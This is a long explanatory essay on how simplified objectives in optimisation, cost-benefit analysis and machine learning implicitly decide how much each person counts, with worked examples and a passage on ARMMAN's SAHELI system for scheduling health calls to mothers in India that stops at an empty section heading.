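# Simplified objectives in AI, public health and welfare economics: when convenience decides how much each person counts

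## How an objective gives each person a weight

In optimisation, an objective is the quantity that an algorithm makes as large, or as small, as it can. Routing software for a delivery firm might minimise fuel. A formula that ranks patients for donated livers might maximise years of life, and the training process behind a chatbot maximises a score that roughly reflects what people like in an answer. When the outcomes affect people, the objective also determines how much each person counts. The specifier, the person or body that decides what goes into the objective, sometimes chooses these weights deliberately. Often, though, the weights are a side effect of choosing an objective that a computer could solve, that kept the mathematics neat, or that could be calculated from the available data.

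Economists have argued about such weights for most of a century, mostly over how governments should add up costs and benefits, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. The account of which objectives are hard to maximise comes from computer science.

### From outcomes to a single score

*Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) explains that an optimisation problem has three parts. The decision variables are whatever the decision-maker can change, the constraints rule out some choices, and the objective scores the rest. When fitting a straight line to data, for example, the decision variables are the line's slope and height, there are no constraints, and the usual objective, to be minimised, is the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the data points. Suppose each point is a patient and the line predicts how much care that patient needs.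 Because the gaps are squared, one patient with an error of ten adds as much to the total as a hundred patients with errors of one. Laufer and colleagues note that modellers sometimes choose a measure of error simply because it is easy to compute with.

An objective about people usually works in two stages. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, write it as $W(U(d))$, where $d$ lists who gets what, $U$ converts each person's share into a benefit to that person, and $W$ combines those benefits into a single score for society. $W$ is called a social welfare function, and the option with the highest score counts as the best. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, say the idea appeals to AI developers because they already train systems by maximising a number. Korinek and Balwit add that social welfare functions, as people commonly use them, depend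 only on consequences and may miss duties that a society cares about. Using them also assumes that society can rank every option against every other, which real societies often can't do.

Four rules come up again and again. For $n$ people with benefits $u_1, \dots, u_n$, they are:

- the plain sum, or utilitarian rule: $W = u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_n$
- the weighted sum: $W = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + w_nu_n$, where $w_i$ is a number the specifier picks for person $i$
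- the minimum, or maximin rule, associated with the philosopher John Rawls: $W = \min(u_1, \dots, u_n)$
- the product, or Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash: $W = u_1 \times u_2 \times \dots \times u_n$

(Many papers take the $n$th root of the product. That changes the score but not the ranking.)

Suppose a health service must choose between two plans for three people, Ana, Ben and Cal. Plan X gives them 10, 10 and 1 healthy years, and Plan Y gives them 6 each. X has the higher sum, 21 to 18, but Y has the higher minimum, 6 to 1, and the higher product, 216 to 100. X provides three more healthy years in total but leaves Cal with only one, and the choice of rule decides which of those facts matters more.

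The same clash appears in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) give each user a separate reward and observe that an equally weighted sum ranks rewards of 10 and 0 above 4 and 4. They imagine a logistics company whose new system maximises completed deliveries. Deliveries go up, but service to some locations gets much worse. The engineers raise the reward for those locations, and then service to others gets worse.

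### Four places where weights enter

A person's weight is how much a unit of benefit to them adds to the objective, compared with the same unit to someone else. The people who specify an objective sometimes write its weights down. Other weights are implied, meaning that nobody wrote them down but an outsider can work them out from how a system ranks people or options. Both kinds enter an objective in four places: who is in the formula, what unit of benefit it counts, the number that multiplies each person's benefit, and the shape of the rule that combines people's benefits. Small changes to the example show the effect of each.

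| Objective | Plan X | Plan Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 21 | 18 | X |
| Minimum | 1 | 6 | Y |
| Product | 100 | 216 | Y |
| Sum, Cal left out | 20 | 12 | X |
| Minimum, Cal left out | 10 | 6 | X |
| Product, Cal left out | 100 | 36 | X |
| Sum, Cal's benefit in months | 32 | 84 | Y |
| Minimum, Cal's benefit in months | 10 | 6 | X |
| Product, Cal's benefit in months | 1,200 | 2,592 | Y |
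| Sum, Cal's benefit counted double | 22 | 24 | Y |

Leaving Cal out is the most drastic change. X then wins under every rule, even the minimum, which is meant to protect whoever is worst off. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, treats this as a question of standing, a term borrowed from law, and illustrates it with self-driving cars. Fast driving suits the passengers, but slower driving saves energy, which is better for almost everyone else. A car that learns its style from its passengers therefore gives everyone outside it a weight of zero. Baum cites a finding that energy use per mile can vary by 13% depending on how the car is programmed, which adds up to a great deal of fuel across a worldwide fleet. Designers can't leave the question of standing to the machine either, because any procedure for settling it already includes some people and excludes others.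 The excluded groups can be large, since children under 15 make up about a quarter of humanity and people not yet born could vastly outnumber everyone now alive.

An objective can leave people out without anyone meaning them harm. Chen and Hooker's running example is a bank's mortgage decisions, which might affect the applicants, the bank, its stockholders and the community at large. They include only the applicants, "for simplicity".

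The rows that count Cal's benefit in months show how the choice of unit affects each objective, although nobody would knowingly add one person's months to another person's years. Switching to months multiplies Cal's weight in the sum by twelve, and Y wins. It also records Cal's one year as 12, so Cal no longer looks worst off and the minimum now picks X. Only the product gives the same result as before, since both plans' scores go up twelvefold. Fan and colleagues count it as a practical advantage of Nash welfare that engineers need not tune the scale of each person's reward. In practice, the problem arises when specifiers count in a unit that is worth more to some people than to others, usually money.

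Multipliers are the weights that most people would recognise as weights. With a multiplier of $w$ on Cal's benefit, X scores $20 + w$ and Y scores $12 + 6w$, so Y wins as soon as $w$ passes 1.6. In government cost–benefit analysis the multipliers usually depend on income, on the reasoning that an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Acland (2025), in *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective*, sets out the standard formula:

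$$w_i = \left(\frac{y_i}{y_m}\right)^{-\varepsilon}$$

Here $y_i$ is the person's income, $y_m$ is the median income, and $\varepsilon$ measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. Estimates of $\varepsilon$ run from about 1.2 to 2.0, so the weight for somebody on half the median income is between 2.3 and 4. In Acland's example, the weight is about 2.5 for a household at the 25th percentile of US income, 1 at the median and about 0.5 at the 75th percentile. At very low incomes the weights become so large that effects on the poorest could outweigh all others, so Acland caps the weights at 5 and stops them falling below 0.2. He calls these limits arbitrary and cares more that analysts agree on some limits soon, so that they can compare their results.

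The shape of a rule can also weight people, without an explicit multiplier. Under plan X, one more healthy year for Ana raises the product from 100 to 110, while one more for Cal raises it to 200. Cal's next year therefore counts ten times as much as Ana's, because Ana already has ten times as many years. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) gives the general version of this exchange rate for a family of rules that runs from the sum to the minimum. Under the minimum, Cal has all of the weight, so the service could take eight years each from Ana and Ben without changing the score.

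Chen and Hooker tested several combining rules on German credit records for 1,000 people. They trained a model on 800 of them to predict who would repay, then divided a fixed budget among the other 200. They changed only the combining rule and kept the predictions and budget the same. Maximising the sum gave older applicants a larger share of what they had requested than younger ones, because the model predicted that they were more likely to repay. Maximising the sum of logarithms, which ranks options just as the product does, brought the two groups' shares closer together but lowered the overall share of requests that the bank met. The test was small and used randomly generated loan requests.

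### What "no weights" means

An objective without multipliers still has weights. As Fleurbaey and Hammitt point out in *The Right Numeraire or the Just Weights?* (2024), "unweighted" cost–benefit analysis means analysis with equal weights. Those weights are equal per unit of whatever the objective counts, so in a plain sum of healthy years, each year counts the same no matter who gets it. Many people find that attractive, and it's a reasonable view of health. It also implies that taking Cal's only year and giving it to Ana, who has ten, makes the outcome no better or worse.

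When benefits are measured in money, weighting every dollar equally gives people unequal weights. Suppose a clean-air rule would give Ana and Cal one extra healthy year each. Ana is rich and would pay $50,000 for it; Cal is poor and would pay $10,000. An unweighted analysis then counts Ana's year as worth five times Cal's. Measuring benefits in years of life instead creates a different bias. People part more easily with what they have plenty of, so those who expect long lives will tend to offer more years for the same good, and the analysis will favor them over those who expect short lives. Fleurbaey and Hammitt think this second bias may be the more important one to avoid, since longevity is arguably more basic than money, but they recommend using explicit weights rather than searching for a perfect unit.

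Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, make a parallel argument about prediction. Classifiers are usually trained to maximise accuracy, the share of cases they get right. Because accuracy is an average over people, it is itself a social welfare function, in which each person's benefit is a correct prediction and everyone's weight is 1. Their example is a school with money to help some students pass an exit exam. It trains a model to predict which students would pass because of the help, and admits those students. Maximising accuracy here takes no account of who gets the help, or of how much passing would be worth to each student. A school could defend that choice, but it would need a reason other than the model's accuracy.

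Equal weights per dollar make good sense if taxes and benefits already distribute money as well as possible. A small shift of money from one person to another then does neither good nor harm, so the analyst can ignore who gains. The argument is sound under that assumption, but the assumption is a strong one. Fleurbaey and Hammitt add that the argument can hardly apply to life years, which no government redistributes directly. They also argue that no set of weights is free of value judgements, not even one derived from surveys of life satisfaction. This claim is part of an older philosophical dispute about values in models.

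### Three kinds of tractability, and one thing that isn't

Specifiers who choose a simple objective usually say that the alternative was not tractable, meaning not workable in practice. The word covers three different complaints:

- Computational: can a computer find the best option in a reasonable time? For the plain sum it can, by giving each item to whoever values it most.
- Analytical: is the mathematics well behaved? If every extra dollar adds the same amount to anyone's welfare, the weights in a sum all equal 1 and drop out of the formula.
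- Informational: do the data exist? An agency can't weight people by income if nobody recorded their incomes.

The complaint that some objectives are hard to compute has the most precise theory behind it. Suppose a charity has fifty indivisible items to share among three people. There are more than $10^{23}$ ways to do it. Maximising the sum is still easy, because the best person to receive each item doesn't depend on who gets the others. For the product or the minimum it does depend on that, so the items can't be assigned separately. *APX-Hardness of Maximizing Nash Social Welfare with Indivisible Items* (Lee, 2015) calls maximising the average "computationally very easy" and proves that Nash welfare is NP-hard even to approximate beyond a certain closeness. NP-hard means, roughly, that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time and that most computer scientists doubt there is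 one. *Maximizing p-Mean Social Welfare in the High-Multiplicity Setting* (Nguyen and Elbassioni, 2026) shows that both the product and the minimum are NP-hard to maximise exactly with as few as three types of item, if there can be many copies of each.

These results concern exact or very close answers in the worst case. The same paper by Nguyen and Elbassioni contains an algorithm for both the product and the minimum that, for any fixed number of item types, gets as close to the best possible score as the user likes, in time that grows at a manageable rate. For Nash welfare with no limit on the number of types, they cite an earlier method that guarantees about 69% of the best score, and a proof that guaranteeing more than about 94% is NP-hard. Fan and colleagues prove that Nash welfare is intractable in reinforcement learning too, but they also build a learning algorithm for it that beats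 weighted sums in two simulated environments. NP-hardness is therefore a good reason not to promise the exact optimum, but a much weaker reason to fall back on the plain sum, particularly when there are few item types.

Assumptions made for analytical convenience tend to have larger consequences than they appear to. The weights drop out if the analyst assumes that a dollar adds the same welfare to a rich person as to a poor one. Fleurbaey and Hammitt show that every distribution of money is then equally good, provided none is wasted. An analyst who makes this assumption for convenience has therefore taken a position on inequality. Modellers also change the problem itself, commonly through a relaxation, which replaces a hard optimisation problem with an easier one that allows more solutions, in the hope that its solution is close to the original's.

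Missing data can be a real barrier to weighting, or analysts can treat it as one out of habit. Acland writes that income weights have a reputation for being impracticable mainly because analysts lack income figures for the people a policy affects. He proposes using survey records on households that can plausibly stand in for those people. He acknowledges that this takes approximating assumptions, but it makes a weighted analysis feasible for many federal agencies.

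Political feasibility is whether anyone will adopt a solution, which is separate from whether a computer can find it. Laufer and colleagues give an example from finance. Mathematicians had worked out how optimisation could improve the way firms spread their investments, but firms were slow to adopt it because using the tools properly meant reorganising the firm, and managers did not want to cede decisions to quantitative analysts.

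US income weights met the same kind of obstacle. The Biden administration revised Circular A-4, the main guidance on how federal agencies analyse regulations, to include income weights. In 2024 Acland worked at the Food and Drug Administration on the first weighted analysis to appear in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal. The Trump administration rescinded the revisions in 2025. By then the formula was settled and at least one agency had shown that it could find the data, but better income data would not have answered the opposition. Viscusi (2024), in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function*, complained that the guidance had relegated its weighting formula to footnotes, although the formula was a "stark departure" from analysis based on efficiency.

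## When a convenient assumption is also a moral one

One agency might leave income weights out of its analysis because it has no income data, even though it wanted to use them. Another might leave them out because it believes that a dollar should count the same for everybody. Only the first agency let tractability decide how much each person counts, but both publish the same formula, so readers can't tell from it which reason applied.

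### When tractability decides

Let $w$ be the weighting that the specifier chose, and $w^*$ the one they would have chosen, with the same values and beliefs, if all the options had been equally easy to compute or measure. Tractability determined the weighting if $w \neq w^*$.

If $w$ and $w^*$ match, the specifier made a considered choice that happens to be simple. A factual idealisation simplifies something about the world but leaves the weights unchanged. Laufer and colleagues describe a logistics company that plans its routes as if its trucks always got the same mileage, so that it doesn't have to measure the effects of speed, traffic lights and fuel grade. In an error, the specifier chose $w$ but somebody built a system that uses a different weighting.

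| Why the analysis has no income weights | Kind of case | What the agency does when good income data arrive |
|---|---|---|
| The agency had no income data | Tractability decided | Adds the weights |
| It thinks every dollar should count the same | Considered choice | Changes nothing |
| It assumed that everyone affected earns about the same | Factual idealisation | Corrects the incomes, and adds weights if they differ much |
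| An analyst deleted the weights by accident | Error | Changes nothing until someone spots the mistake |

Telling these cases apart takes evidence about the people who specified the objective, because the optimisation problem is the same in both. Laufer and colleagues imagine a shirt company that minimises the cost of its textiles and so switches to a factory with dangerous working conditions. If the people who specified the objective didn't know about the conditions, they were careless, but if they did know, they left working conditions out on purpose.

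The best evidence that an assumption was made for convenience is an admission, and Chen and Hooker's "for simplicity" comes close to one. Cherrier's history of tractability in economics, *The Price of Virtue*, quotes a fuller one from the economists Robert Lucas and Thomas Sargent. In 1979 they wrote that most applied work used linear models for "only compelling technical reasons given today's computer technology". They said that going beyond linear models required no new statistical principles, just "a much higher computer bill".

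The definition doesn't clearly cover the many specifiers who never think about weights, because there may be no fact about what they would otherwise have chosen. For example, a team might minimise squared error only because its software does so by default. If squared error became the default because it was easy to compute, tractability still seems to explain the team's choice.

### Unrealistic assumptions about facts

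Economists have long thought about convenient falsehoods because their models contain many of them. Milton Friedman defended their use, claiming that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". Musgrave (1981), in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, replied that Friedman had failed to distinguish three types of assumption.

Suppose a physicist assumes that a ball rolling down a ramp meets no friction. This could be a negligibility assumption, meaning that friction has too little effect to matter. It could be a domain assumption, meaning that the theory applies only to ramps with almost no friction. Or it could be a heuristic assumption, which simplifies the early steps of the reasoning so that the physicist can add friction later. The physicist might write the same sentence in each case. Hindriks (2006), in *Tractability assumptions and the Musgrave-Maki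 typology*, therefore separates the first-order assumption (there is no friction) from the second-order assumption, which gives the reason for making it.

Hindriks also proposed the tractability assumption. People make one because they couldn't otherwise solve a problem, or couldn't solve it as easily, and they usually believe it is false. Hindriks (2005) gives a famous example in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*. In 1957 Robert Solow set out to measure productivity growth, the part of growth in output that growth in labour and capital doesn't account for. The calculation weights each input by its share of costs. Those shares depend on marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, which statistical agencies don't normally report. Solow therefore assumed perfect competition, under which marginal cost equals price, because prices are easy to look up. He also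 had to assume it in the markets for labour and capital, and regarded that as a drawback of his method. Hindriks takes this to mean that Solow would rather not have made the assumption, which amounts to the comparison between $w$ and $w^*$.

The assumption affected the results. Solow's measure showed productivity growing faster in booms than in recessions. In the 1980s, Robert Hall argued that this pattern arose at least partly because firms with market power charge more than marginal cost. Solow's formula counted some of the effect of that mark-up as productivity. The economist Roeger later found that mark-ups explained more than 90% of the gap between two versions of Solow's measure that should, in theory, have agreed.

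Hall needed a convenient assumption of his own, that productivity grows at a constant rate apart from random variation. He thought shocks to productivity were unimportant, so for him this was a negligibility assumption. Economists who think such shocks drive the business cycle could make the same assumption only for tractability, if they made it at all. The type of assumption therefore depends on what the person making it believes. For the same reason, tractability can determine one person's choice of a formula but not another's, even when both choose the same one.

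In *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) write that the falsehood in a tractability assumption is "hoped to be irrelevant" to the result. Modellers can test that hope, they explain, by replacing the assumption with a different one, often just as false, and deriving the result again. If the result still holds after several such swaps, it's less likely to be an artefact of any one assumption.

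Fuller (2025), in *Tractability assumptions and derivational robustness, a match made in heaven?*, objects that tractability assumptions share a motive but don't all raise the same worry. Some have a correct replacement. Isaac Newton treated each planet as if it were alone with the sun, because the mathematics for handling the pull of the other planets came only after his death. Later astronomers could include them. But economists who pick a curve to link two quantities may have no correct curve to replace it with, only other rough ones. Fuller's distinction matters a good deal when the assumption is about values.

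### The same assumptions about values

Philosophers have written far less about idealised values than about idealised facts. Beck and Jahn, in *Normative Models and Their Success*, are surprised that so few people have asked what makes a model successful when it is meant to guide action. Colyvan (2013), in *Idealisations in normative models*, suspects that many supposed norms of rationality are "mere idealisations invoked to make life easier", like treating a fluid as incompressible. Musgrave's types of assumption apply reasonably well to weights, but each raises a moral question.

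Negligibility is the easiest to check. Suppose the health service choosing a plan for Ana, Ben and Cal leaves out a multiplier for Cal. The better-scoring plan changes when the multiplier reaches 1.6, so leaving it out makes no difference if the service would have used 1.3, but leads to the wrong plan by the service's own standards if it would have used 2. The service can check this without agreeing on an exact number. Still, a difference that is negligible in the total can matter to one person. Near 1.6 the two plans score almost the same, but the choice between them still determines whether Cal gets five more healthy years.

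A domain assumption about values limits where a weighting applies. For example, if an analyst weights every dollar equally on the assumption that taxes and benefits have already dealt with inequality, the analyst needs to show that this is at least roughly true for the people in question.

Heuristic assumptions are more troublesome, because they depend on somebody replacing them later. An economist can treat everyone alike in one paper and add inequality in the next, and nobody goes without treatment in the meantime. A working system allocates resources from its first day, so people can go without treatment before anyone revises the assumption. Even in economics, researchers often don't write the second paper. Cherrier describes a "tractability trap", in which economists make an assumption temporarily, enough colleagues copy it, and it becomes a convention.

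One of Cherrier's examples in effect concerns how much each person counts. Macroeconomists made some models tractable by replacing the population with a single "representative agent". That let them study booms and slumps, but a model with one person in it can't show who gains and who loses. Cherrier also quotes Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez on a well-known model in which the best tax on capital is zero. They thought that result unrealistic and said the model survived because there was no tractable alternative.

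Tractability assumptions also appear in objectives. Since the 1960s, macroeconomists have commonly described a central bank's goal with a quadratic loss function, which squares the distance from each target. Cherrier explains that this makes the problem much easier to solve, because the bank needs only the expected values of uncertain quantities, not their full distributions. It also makes inflation one point above target exactly as bad as inflation one point below, although the two can hurt different people. They may be equally bad, but the convenience of squaring is not evidence of that.

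Fuller's distinction shows the limit of the comparison with science. Astronomers could correct Newton's simplification because they could observe the other planets, but no observation can show how much a year of Cal's life ought to count. Robustness checks still help, since they show whether a decision depends on the weights. When it does, more data may narrow the disagreement, but someone eventually has to choose the weights on moral grounds.

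Factual assumptions can also have moral effects if their errors fall more heavily on some people than on others. Laufer and colleagues cite an algorithm that helped distribute health services and scored 200 million Americans a year. Its developers trained it to predict future health costs as a proxy for health needs, a seemingly factual simplification. Because Black patients had historically had less access to care, their costs understated their needs, and the scores directed fewer of them to extra help. The proxy in effect gave Black patients a lower weight, without anyone having to specify one.

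### How modellers describe their choices

It is hard to say how often tractability decides the choice of objective, partly because the people who specify objectives tend to have several motives at once. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) describes the welfare functions that economists commonly use in realistic policy problems as "pragmatic", meaning that economists justify them with some mixture of guesswork about society's values, research into what people prefer, and concern for tractability. This mixture makes the definition above hard to apply. A study might add up everyone's benefits because the public favours that rule, or because the economist couldn't have solved the problem otherwise, and the phrase "pragmatic welfare function" covers both.

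Interviews can reveal more about modellers' motives. For *Social, ethical, and other value judgments in health economics modelling*, Harvard, Werker and Silva (2020) interviewed 22 professionals who worked on health economics models in British Columbia. They found that social values influenced early decisions about a model, its assumptions, trade-offs between desirable features, and how much evidence the modellers required. They define a value judgement as a decision where scientists agree that there is more than one legitimate way to proceed, and where the choice could have social or ethical consequences. The small, local sample can't show how common these influences are, and the study covers value judgements of all kinds, not just weights. But the findings suggest that ethics enters the modelling before officials read the results.

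*'Managing values' in health economics modelling* (Harvard and Winsberg, 2024) gives examples from a model of asthma in Canada. The model's developers want to know whether indoor air filters are worth their cost over the next 16 years. The answer depends partly on future wildfires, which current climate models can't predict adequately. The developers could assume that fires will keep getting worse or use a range that includes milder years. Both approaches are scientifically defensible, and the choice affects how worthwhile the filters look. Even the decision to study filters rather than, say, ways to cut unnecessary antibiotic use draws attention to one remedy at the expense of others.

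Much of the philosophical debate about such judgements concerns inductive risk, the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a scientific hypothesis. Suppose the asthma modellers must decide whether the filters are worth buying. If they wrongly say yes, the health system wastes money that could have helped other patients. If they wrongly say no, some people have asthma attacks that a filter would have prevented. No amount of evidence can eliminate the risk, so the modellers must decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad each mistake would be. The philosopher Richard Rudner made an early version of this argument in 1953, and Heather Douglas revived it in 2000. The argument shows how values enter science through uncertainty about the facts, but choosing weights would require a value judgement even without uncertainty. Modellers who knew exactly what a filter would do for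 each person would still have to decide how much each person's health should count.

Laufer and colleagues extend the point to optimisation as a whole. They argue that being quantitative doesn't make optimisation ethically neutral, because people make normative choices at every stage, from modelling and measuring to computing an answer and applying it. In one of their examples, a city that needs buses can hire private companies that maximise profit while guaranteeing some service to poor neighbourhoods, or it can run the buses itself and maximise access within a budget. Both versions include access and money, but access is only a constraint for the companies, so they have no reason to provide more than the minimum. It is the objective for the city, which will provide as much as it can afford. An optimisation problem can therefore include everyone's interests and still give some of them very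 little weight.

### The argument against choosing weights for ease

The case against letting tractability decide is short enough to write as two premises and a conclusion:

- Every objective ranks people's claims against each other.
- How easy a weighting is to compute has no bearing on whose claim is stronger.
- So a weighting that someone chose only for its ease lacks a moral reason.

When options favour different people, picking the one with the highest score puts some people's benefits ahead of others'. *Ethical frameworks should be applied to computational modelling of infectious disease interventions* makes this case for epidemic models. Thousands of these models now simulate public health measures, and they imply priorities for decision makers whether or not the modellers meant to set any. Not every objective ranks people's claims in this way. If one option is best for everyone, there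 are no competing claims to rank, and economists sometimes use optimisation only to describe how people behave.

The economist Paul Samuelson would have answered that analysts don't rank people. In 1947 he wrote that an economist may legitimately examine the consequences of value judgements "whether or not they are shared by the theorist". As Manski reads him, choosing the welfare function is society's responsibility. This is a good defence of an economist who works out the best policy under a sum, a product and a minimum of people's welfare, and then lets an elected government choose. It's a weaker defence if the economist can solve only the sum, because society then has only one option. It doesn't cover a system that starts allocating resources as soon as it is deployed, unless someone with the authority to choose its objective did so beforehand.

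The premise about ease seems almost too obvious to need defending, since a faster computer doesn't make Cal's need more or less urgent. In a related dispute, some philosophers hold that the simplest theory that fits the data, which many scientists prefer, is also the most likely to be true. Manski knows of no serious foundation for that belief, although he accepts that simplicity may be relevant when comparing how hard algorithms are to run. If simplicity is doubtful evidence about the world, it's hard to see how it could be evidence about what people deserve.

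The best reply is that a rule nobody can use helps nobody. Economists have defended tractable models on similar grounds since at least the 1930s. Joan Robinson wrote in 1932 that manageable assumptions were likely to be unreal, and sided with the manageable ones, though she later recanted. The point has moral force when applied to objectives, since a food bank that spends a month calculating how best to share out its vegetables will have nothing left to share. That is a good reason for using some workable rule, but not for choosing any particular one, and there are usually several, including Acland's survey-based income weights and approximate versions of the product rule.

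Cost makes the reply stronger. An income survey uses money that could have paid for treatment, so equal weights might be better even for the poor patients whom income weights would favour. Sometimes this will be true, and a specifier who has found it so by comparing the survey's cost with the good it would do has a moral reason for the simple rule. The argument therefore applies only to specifiers who never made the comparison. The comparison itself needs weights, but rough ones will often do.

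Simple rules may also have moral advantages. If every healthy year counts the same, patients can work out roughly where they stand, journalists can check the sums, and there is no multiplier for a lobby group to push up. A specifier who picks a simple rule for these reasons has made a considered choice. But these are reasons to prefer rules that people can understand, which aren't always the rules that are easy to compute. Making the worst-off person as well off as possible is a simple goal to state, but with indivisible items it is NP-hard. A model with millions of fitted parameters can score a patient in a fraction of a second, but no patient could predict the score. Simple rules also aren't always hard to manipulate, since anyone who knows that a formula counts only one thing knows what to exaggerate.

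The conclusion holds but is modest, because a weighting that lacks a moral reason may still be the right one. Somebody could then supply the reason later without changing the formula. But reasons supplied later deserve some suspicion. Laufer and colleagues point out that any decision can be the "optimal" solution to some optimisation problem, given a narrow enough set of options and a suitable objective, so people can build the problem around a decision they have already made. One way to test a late reason is to ask whether the specifier would still have given it if a different formula had been the convenient one.

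## Adding up equal rewards: choosing which mothers in India get a health call

The Indian nonprofit ARMMAN runs mMitra, a phone service that plays recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers in Mumbai, Pune and nearby areas. Each woman who enrols gets a weekly message of a minute or two, matched to the stage of her pregnancy or her baby's age, until the baby is a year old. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line. Many gradually stop listening, and roughly 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can phone a woman to answer her questions and encourage her to keep listening, but ARMMAN has only a few dozen callers for thousands of women.

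In April 2022 ARMMAN began using a system called SAHELI to choose whom to call each week. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) report in *Decisions and Deployment* that it served more than 350,000 mothers in a project that ended in the summer of 2025. SAHELI's objective adds one point for each woman who listens in a given week, and has no term for her health or how badly she needs the advice.

### How phone calls become a restless bandit

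SAHELI treats the weekly choice as a restless multi-armed bandit. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits": a gambler facing a row of them has to decide which arms to pull. Here each woman is an arm, and pulling it means phoning her. The bandit is "restless" because a woman's listening can change whether or not anyone phones. The model has five parts:

- State: $s = 1$ if the woman listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds that week, and $s = 0$ if she didn't.
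- Action: $a = 1$ if a health worker calls her, and $a = 0$ if not.
- Transition probabilities: $P_i(s, a)$ is the chance that woman $i$ listens next week, given her state and whether she gets a call. Two states and two actions make four numbers per woman.
- Budget: health workers can make at most $K$ calls a week.
- Reward: $R(s) = s$, so a woman adds 1 in a week when she listens and 0 otherwise.

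The software estimates the transition probabilities from past listening records and from details that women give when they register, such as age, education, income and whether they own a phone. It then looks for the schedule of calls that maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_{i,t}$$

where $N$ is the number of women, $t$ counts weeks, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1, which makes later weeks count for less.

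The exact best schedule can't be computed in practice for a programme of this size. The best use of a call depends on every woman's state, and the number of combined states doubles with each extra woman. Twenty women have about a million combined states, and the 2,127 women in one ARMMAN dataset have more than $10^{640}$. The problem is PSPACE-hard, which implies that it is NP-hard and probably harder still.

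In 1988 the mathematician Peter Whittle published a way round this. The women in the model affect one another only by competing for calls, so Whittle's method replaces the weekly limit with an imaginary subsidy, $\lambda$, which the planner collects for each woman who doesn't get a call. The planner can then solve a separate problem with two states for each woman. With no subsidy, the planner would call anyone who would benefit even slightly, and with a large enough subsidy, the planner would call nobody. A woman's Whittle index is the subsidy at which calling her and not calling her are equally good. The software computes the index for every woman, and health workers phone the $K$ women with the highest values.

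With two states, setting the two options equal gives

$$W_i(s) = \gamma \,\big[P_i(s,1) - P_i(s,0)\big]\,\big[V_i(1) - V_i(0)\big]$$

The first bracket is how much a call raises the woman's chance of listening next week. In the second, $V_i(1)$ and $V_i(0)$ are the future totals the planner can expect from her if she is now listening or not listening, so the bracket is larger for women who tend to keep listening once they start. A woman therefore ranks high if a call would change her behaviour and the change would last. Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of women, and under some technical conditions the schedule gets closer to the best possible one as the programme grows.

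All of this depends on the reward being a sum with a separate term for each woman. *Global Rewards in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Raman, Shi and Fang, 2024) calls that a key limiting assumption. The paper studies food rescue, where a platform notifies volunteers about surplus food to collect. Suppose two volunteers each have a 50% chance of accepting a trip. An additive reward would add the two chances and count one completed trip, but the chance that at least one volunteer accepts is only 75%. Raman and colleagues prove that, for rewards of this general kind, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than about 63% of the best possible score. They also adapt the Whittle index to such rewards. The adapted versions work well when the reward is nearly additive but can do badly when it isn't, so they add a search that takes account of which arms the planner has already picked.

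Adding up the women's rewards is a reasonable approximation for mMitra, since one woman's listening doesn't make another's redundant. But the sum leaves out benefits that spread, such as when a woman passes advice on to her sister, and it doesn't account for how evenly the listening is distributed.

### What one point per listener implies

Suppose health workers have one call left this week and only next week's listening matters. Asha has a low risk of pregnancy complications, and a call would raise her chance of listening from 0.3 to 0.6. Devi has a high risk, and a call would raise her chance of listening from 0.2 to 0.4. The table shows each choice's score under several rules.

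| Objective | Call Asha | Call Devi | Who gets the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.8 | 0.7 | Asha |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.3 | Devi |
| Product | 0.12 | 0.12 | Tie |
| Sum, Devi counted double | 1.0 | 1.1 | Devi |

With equal weights, Asha gets the call, because it would add 0.3 to her chance of listening but only 0.2 to Devi's. If Devi's listening has weight $w$ and Asha's has weight 1, Devi gets the call when $0.2w > 0.3$, that is, when $w > 1.5$. The product of their chances is the same whoever gets the call, because a call would double either woman's chance.

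Weights are just as easy to use in the full model. Multiplying a woman's reward by $w$ also multiplies her Whittle index by $w$, since all the quantities in her separate problem scale together. Weighting by risk would take only one extra multiplication per woman. Computational tractability can explain why SAHELI adds up rewards, but not why the rewards are equal. A more likely explanation is a lack of data, since the phone system records who listened and for how long, but not how much a week of messages is worth to a woman at high risk.

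There are two reasons to give Devi a weight above 1.5. The factual reason is that a week of messages may do more for her health than for Asha's, perhaps because Asha can get the same advice from a doctor or a well-informed relative. In that case, listening is a poor proxy for health, and Devi should get the call even if a unit of health counts equally for everyone. The moral reason is that Devi is worse off, so improving her health matters more.

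The objective also gives less weight to later weeks. *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (Jain, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024), which uses ARMMAN's data, sets the weekly discount factor at 0.99 and lists it in a footnote beside technical settings such as the learning rate. At that rate, a week of listening a year from now counts for only about 59% as much as one today ($0.99^{52} \approx 0.59$). Health economists also discount later benefits, but usually by a few per cent a year.

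A discount factor is attractive mainly because it keeps the total finite. With a factor of 0.99, a woman who listened every week forever would add 100 to the total instead of an infinite amount. Planners can keep it finite in other ways, for example by maximising average listening per week or by stopping the count at a fixed date. Discounting hardly matters over ten weeks, since the tenth week still counts for over 90% as much as the first. It matters more over the time a woman spends in mMitra. Ten extra weeks of listening that start now score higher than sixteen that start in a year, so the objective favours calls that work quickly. For a woman who enrols early in pregnancy, it also gives less weight to messages about her baby's first birthday than to messages about her next check-up.

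### What the trials measured

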